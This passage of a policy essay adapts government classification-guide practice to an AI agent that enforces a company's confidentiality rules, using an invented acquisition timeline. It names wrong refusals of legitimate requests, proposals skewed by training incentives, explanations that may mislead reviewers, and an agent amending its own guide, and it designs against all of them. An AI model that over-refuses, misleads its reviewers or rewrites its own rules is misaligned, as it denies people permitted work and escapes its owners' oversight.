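Each entry names its owner by job title, along with a deputy who can decide when the owner is away. A new finance director must read and sign the entries that come with the job, much as DoD requires the current official to review and sign a guide after a reorganisation changes who is responsible. Lists of owners go out of date quickly. In 2015 DoD told its components to check whether each official with original classification authority still needed it, but only 15 of the 106 security managers who answered a later survey had checked. The State Department had reported 999 positions with that authority when its own lists contained 910.

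Each entry also has an end date, the date of its last review and a version number. The agent's records already give the date of the guide, but if an entry changes at nine in the morning and somebody complains about a message from that day, the date doesn't show which version the agent used.

Five years between reviews is far too long for an agent. An entry that goes wrong at a random moment stays wrong for an average of two and a half years if it is reviewed every five years, and three months if it is reviewed every six months. An agent that uses the entry five times a week would apply it wrongly to about 650 messages under the five-year schedule and about 65 under the six-month one. Some government offices already review their guides more often. ODNI reviews the guides for its research programmes twice a year because the programmes change quickly and some don't last long. The Pentagon's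 AI office considered a single guide for all of the department's AI work but dropped the idea, partly because the subject changed too fast for anyone to maintain the guide.

When an entry reaches its end date, the owner should renew it, replace it with an open entry or delete it. If the owner does nothing, the agent should treat the item like any other it can't place, by withholding it and asking. If the owner still hasn't acted after two weeks, the question should go to the owner's manager, so that a forgetful owner can't keep an expired entry in force indefinitely.

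The company also keeps one log of refusals and leaks, since wrong refusals rarely come to light by themselves. The log records the entry and its version, the recipient's role, the purpose and what happened afterwards, but leaves out the protected fact. The owner then looks for patterns:

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The owner often reverses the agent's refusals | The entry is too broad or omits a proper recipient | Narrow it, or add the recipient and purpose |
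| A leak, and no entry in the agent's record | Nobody wrote one, or the search missed it | Write an interim entry, or repair the search |
| A leak, although the agent found the right entry | The agent misread the entry or overlooked a paraphrase | Clarify the wording, or add a check on outgoing messages |
| Nobody has needed the entry for a year | The secret has expired, or the question is rare | Ask the owner whether disclosure would still do damage |

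In the third pattern, the owner will feel pressure after a leak to broaden the entry, even if the entry was clear and the agent failed to follow it. Broadening it would be a bad correction, because it won't make the agent more likely to follow the entry and it will block messages that were fine before.

The agent and anyone who uses it can dispute an entry. When the agent refuses a colleague's request, it should therefore name the person to ask. Many of the government guides left out this name. The owner answers within five working days. If the colleague still disagrees, a manager who doesn't report to the owner decides. The agent follows the existing entry in the meantime. An agent could easily file more disputes than the panel's six most persistent appellants, so the software should group the agent's disputes by entry and show the owner one case per entry, with a count.

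After every change, the company retests the agent. DoD requires an official's signature for changes to what is classified, but not for administrative changes such as spelling and punctuation. The company can also skip the signature for administrative changes, but it still needs to test them, because small changes in wording can alter a model's decisions. It also needs to run each question repeatedly. If the agent still follows the old entry 10% of the time, five runs have a 59% chance of missing the problem, and thirty runs have a 4% chance.

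### From the first talks to the announcement

The acquisition entry shows how this works over the life of a secret. The dates are invented.

| Date | Event | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The directors approve talks with the target | The finance director signs an interim entry and starts the deal list |
| 26 January | The agent refuses to send the target, which is also a customer, a reminder about an unpaid invoice | An accounts clerk disputes the refusal, and the finance director adds the remark that allows the agent to name the target in ordinary business |
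| 1 March | The company issues a new edition of the guide | The interim entry becomes version 1.0, with 31 December 2028 as the latest end date |
| 7 June | A trade newspaper guesses the target's name | The finance director reviews the entry, keeps it and records the date |
| 10 September | The announcement is one working day away | The finance director signs version 2.0, which doesn't take effect yet |
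| 13 September, 9:00 a.m. | The press release appears | Version 2.0 replaces version 1.0 |

The interim entry is needed because new secrets can arise between editions. Without it, the agent would have had seven weeks of emails about the talks but no decision on who could know about them.

In June the finance director considers the same possibilities as a government official after a leak. The newspaper is guessing, the talks are continuing and a confirmation could still bring in a rival bidder, so the director leaves the entry unchanged. If the newspaper had printed the signed offer, the standard "no comment" might have become pointless for that one company, and the director would have had to decide whether the confidentiality agreement still required that reply. The director should also ask where the newspaper got the name, and search the agent's log for messages that could have revealed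 it.

Version 2.0 needs care because the announcement makes only one fact public, while the original entry covers every possible acquisition, including approaches that failed. If the finance director deleted the entry on Monday morning, the agent could start telling people which other companies had been on the list. The finance director therefore keeps the entry and adds an exception for the announced purchase. The agent may now say whatever is in the press release. The price remains Restricted if the release doesn't give it, and so do any plans for the target's staff. For every other company, the agent still gives the standard reply. Similarly, a DoD official may cancel a guide only when nothing in it is still classified or a new guide covers what remains, and declassified information still needs a separate review before public release.

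The change should take effect once the press release is published, not at a set time. DoD requires an event that somebody can independently verify, and "9:00 on Monday" is only the planned time. If the lawyers find a problem at 8:55 and delay the release, an agent set to switch at 9:00 will announce the purchase before the company does. If the agent switches ten minutes late, a few customers get an outdated "no comment". The finance director should therefore confirm that the release is on the website before version 2.0 takes effect.

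The company can test the new version on Friday, using a copy of the agent that can't send messages and that only people on the deal list can open. The questions should include some whose answers change and some whose answers don't:

| Question from a customer | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you buying them?" | The standard reply | Yes, with a link to the release |
| "Did you look at anyone else?" | The standard reply | The standard reply |
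| "What did you pay?" | The standard reply | Only what the release gives |

### What outlasts a retired entry

In government, a new edition of a guide has to reach everyone who uses it, and some of them will keep using the old one. An agent that reads the guide before each task can start applying a new entry within minutes.

But the old decision may survive in places that the finance director doesn't think of. The program that checks outgoing messages has its own instructions and may keep blocking the target's name. The search index may return version 1.0. The agent's notes from August may include a reminder never to mention the company, and the bank of decided cases may contain three examples of refusing to discuss it. The subsidiary's agent may have a copy of all this. Whoever retires an entry needs a list of these places, and the first test after the switch should send a question through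 the whole system, including the check on outgoing messages.

Another gap arises when an entry changes while the agent is in the middle of a task. If the agent began a reply at 8:50 and sends it at 9:10, it may follow the old wording, which is harmful only if the new wording is stricter. On 11 January, for example, the agent might have been halfway through a newsletter item about the finance director's visit to the target. Just before sending, the software should check whether the entry has changed since the agent started and, if so, make the agent check its draft again.

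Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that an old decision is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it, so an agent trained to avoid the target's name could still be evasive in October. The company should record which entries went into each round of training, and when it retires one of them, it should test the trained model without waiting for a complaint.

A retired entry can take effect again through training data. By September the log contains hundreds of refusals to discuss the target. If the company trains next year's model on the agent's past messages, the new model will learn to refuse too. Version numbers solve most of this problem, because they let the company leave out every message that depended on an entry it has since retired.

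### Proposals from the agent

The agent should be allowed to point out when an entry has stopped making sense, because it sees every refusal and is well placed to notice. For example, it might have told 40 suppliers in a month that it can't give them the new warehouse address, and been overruled by the head of operations each time.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses satellite images for the American government, has a process that could be adapted for correcting entries in a guide for AI agents. Its staff can suggest changes through a searchable online version of its classification guide. A working group with members from each part of the agency prepares the suggestions for the official responsible for the entry, who decides whether to accept them. Staff can use a change as soon as the official approves it, and a new edition of the guide comes out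 about every six months. The Department of Defense reports that changes now take weeks or months instead of years. It gives no figures on how many suggestions officials accept or whether the guide has become more accurate.

An agent could take the employee's place in that process. It could even draft the new entry, since DoD already lets staff without original classification authority prepare decisions for an official to make. But the owner should approve every change.

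The agent doesn't know every reason for an entry. For example, the finance director may have promised the target's owners by phone that their name would stay secret until their own staff had heard the news. The call isn't recorded in any file, so an agent that found the press release could propose opening the entry an hour too soon.

The agent's proposals may also reflect how its developers trained it. If they rewarded it for finishing tasks, it may argue for opening entries that get in the way. If they penalised it mainly for leaks, it may propose more restrictions every week. Either kind of proposal could be well argued, and the Sandia experiment suggested that a model's explanation can mislead the people who review its work.

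Outsiders could also exploit the process. A competitor who wants to know the price a customer pays could have twenty people send plausible requests for it. The log would then show twenty refusals and twenty annoyed correspondents, just as it would if the entry were too strict. A proposal should therefore show how many different people asked, which of them the company could identify, and what damage the existing entry describes, so that the owner sees more than the complaints.

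Requiring owners to approve changes can cause delays. Owners are busy, and the Environmental Protection Agency's guide was delayed for years because it needed one signature. An agent that could amend its own guide would fix the warehouse address the same afternoon, but the head of operations can do that too, with one click on a proposal that includes the new wording. The agent may apply a restriction immediately by withholding an item while it asks. It shouldn't be able to add that temporary restriction to the guide by itself, because the next agent to read the guide would assume somebody had decided on it.
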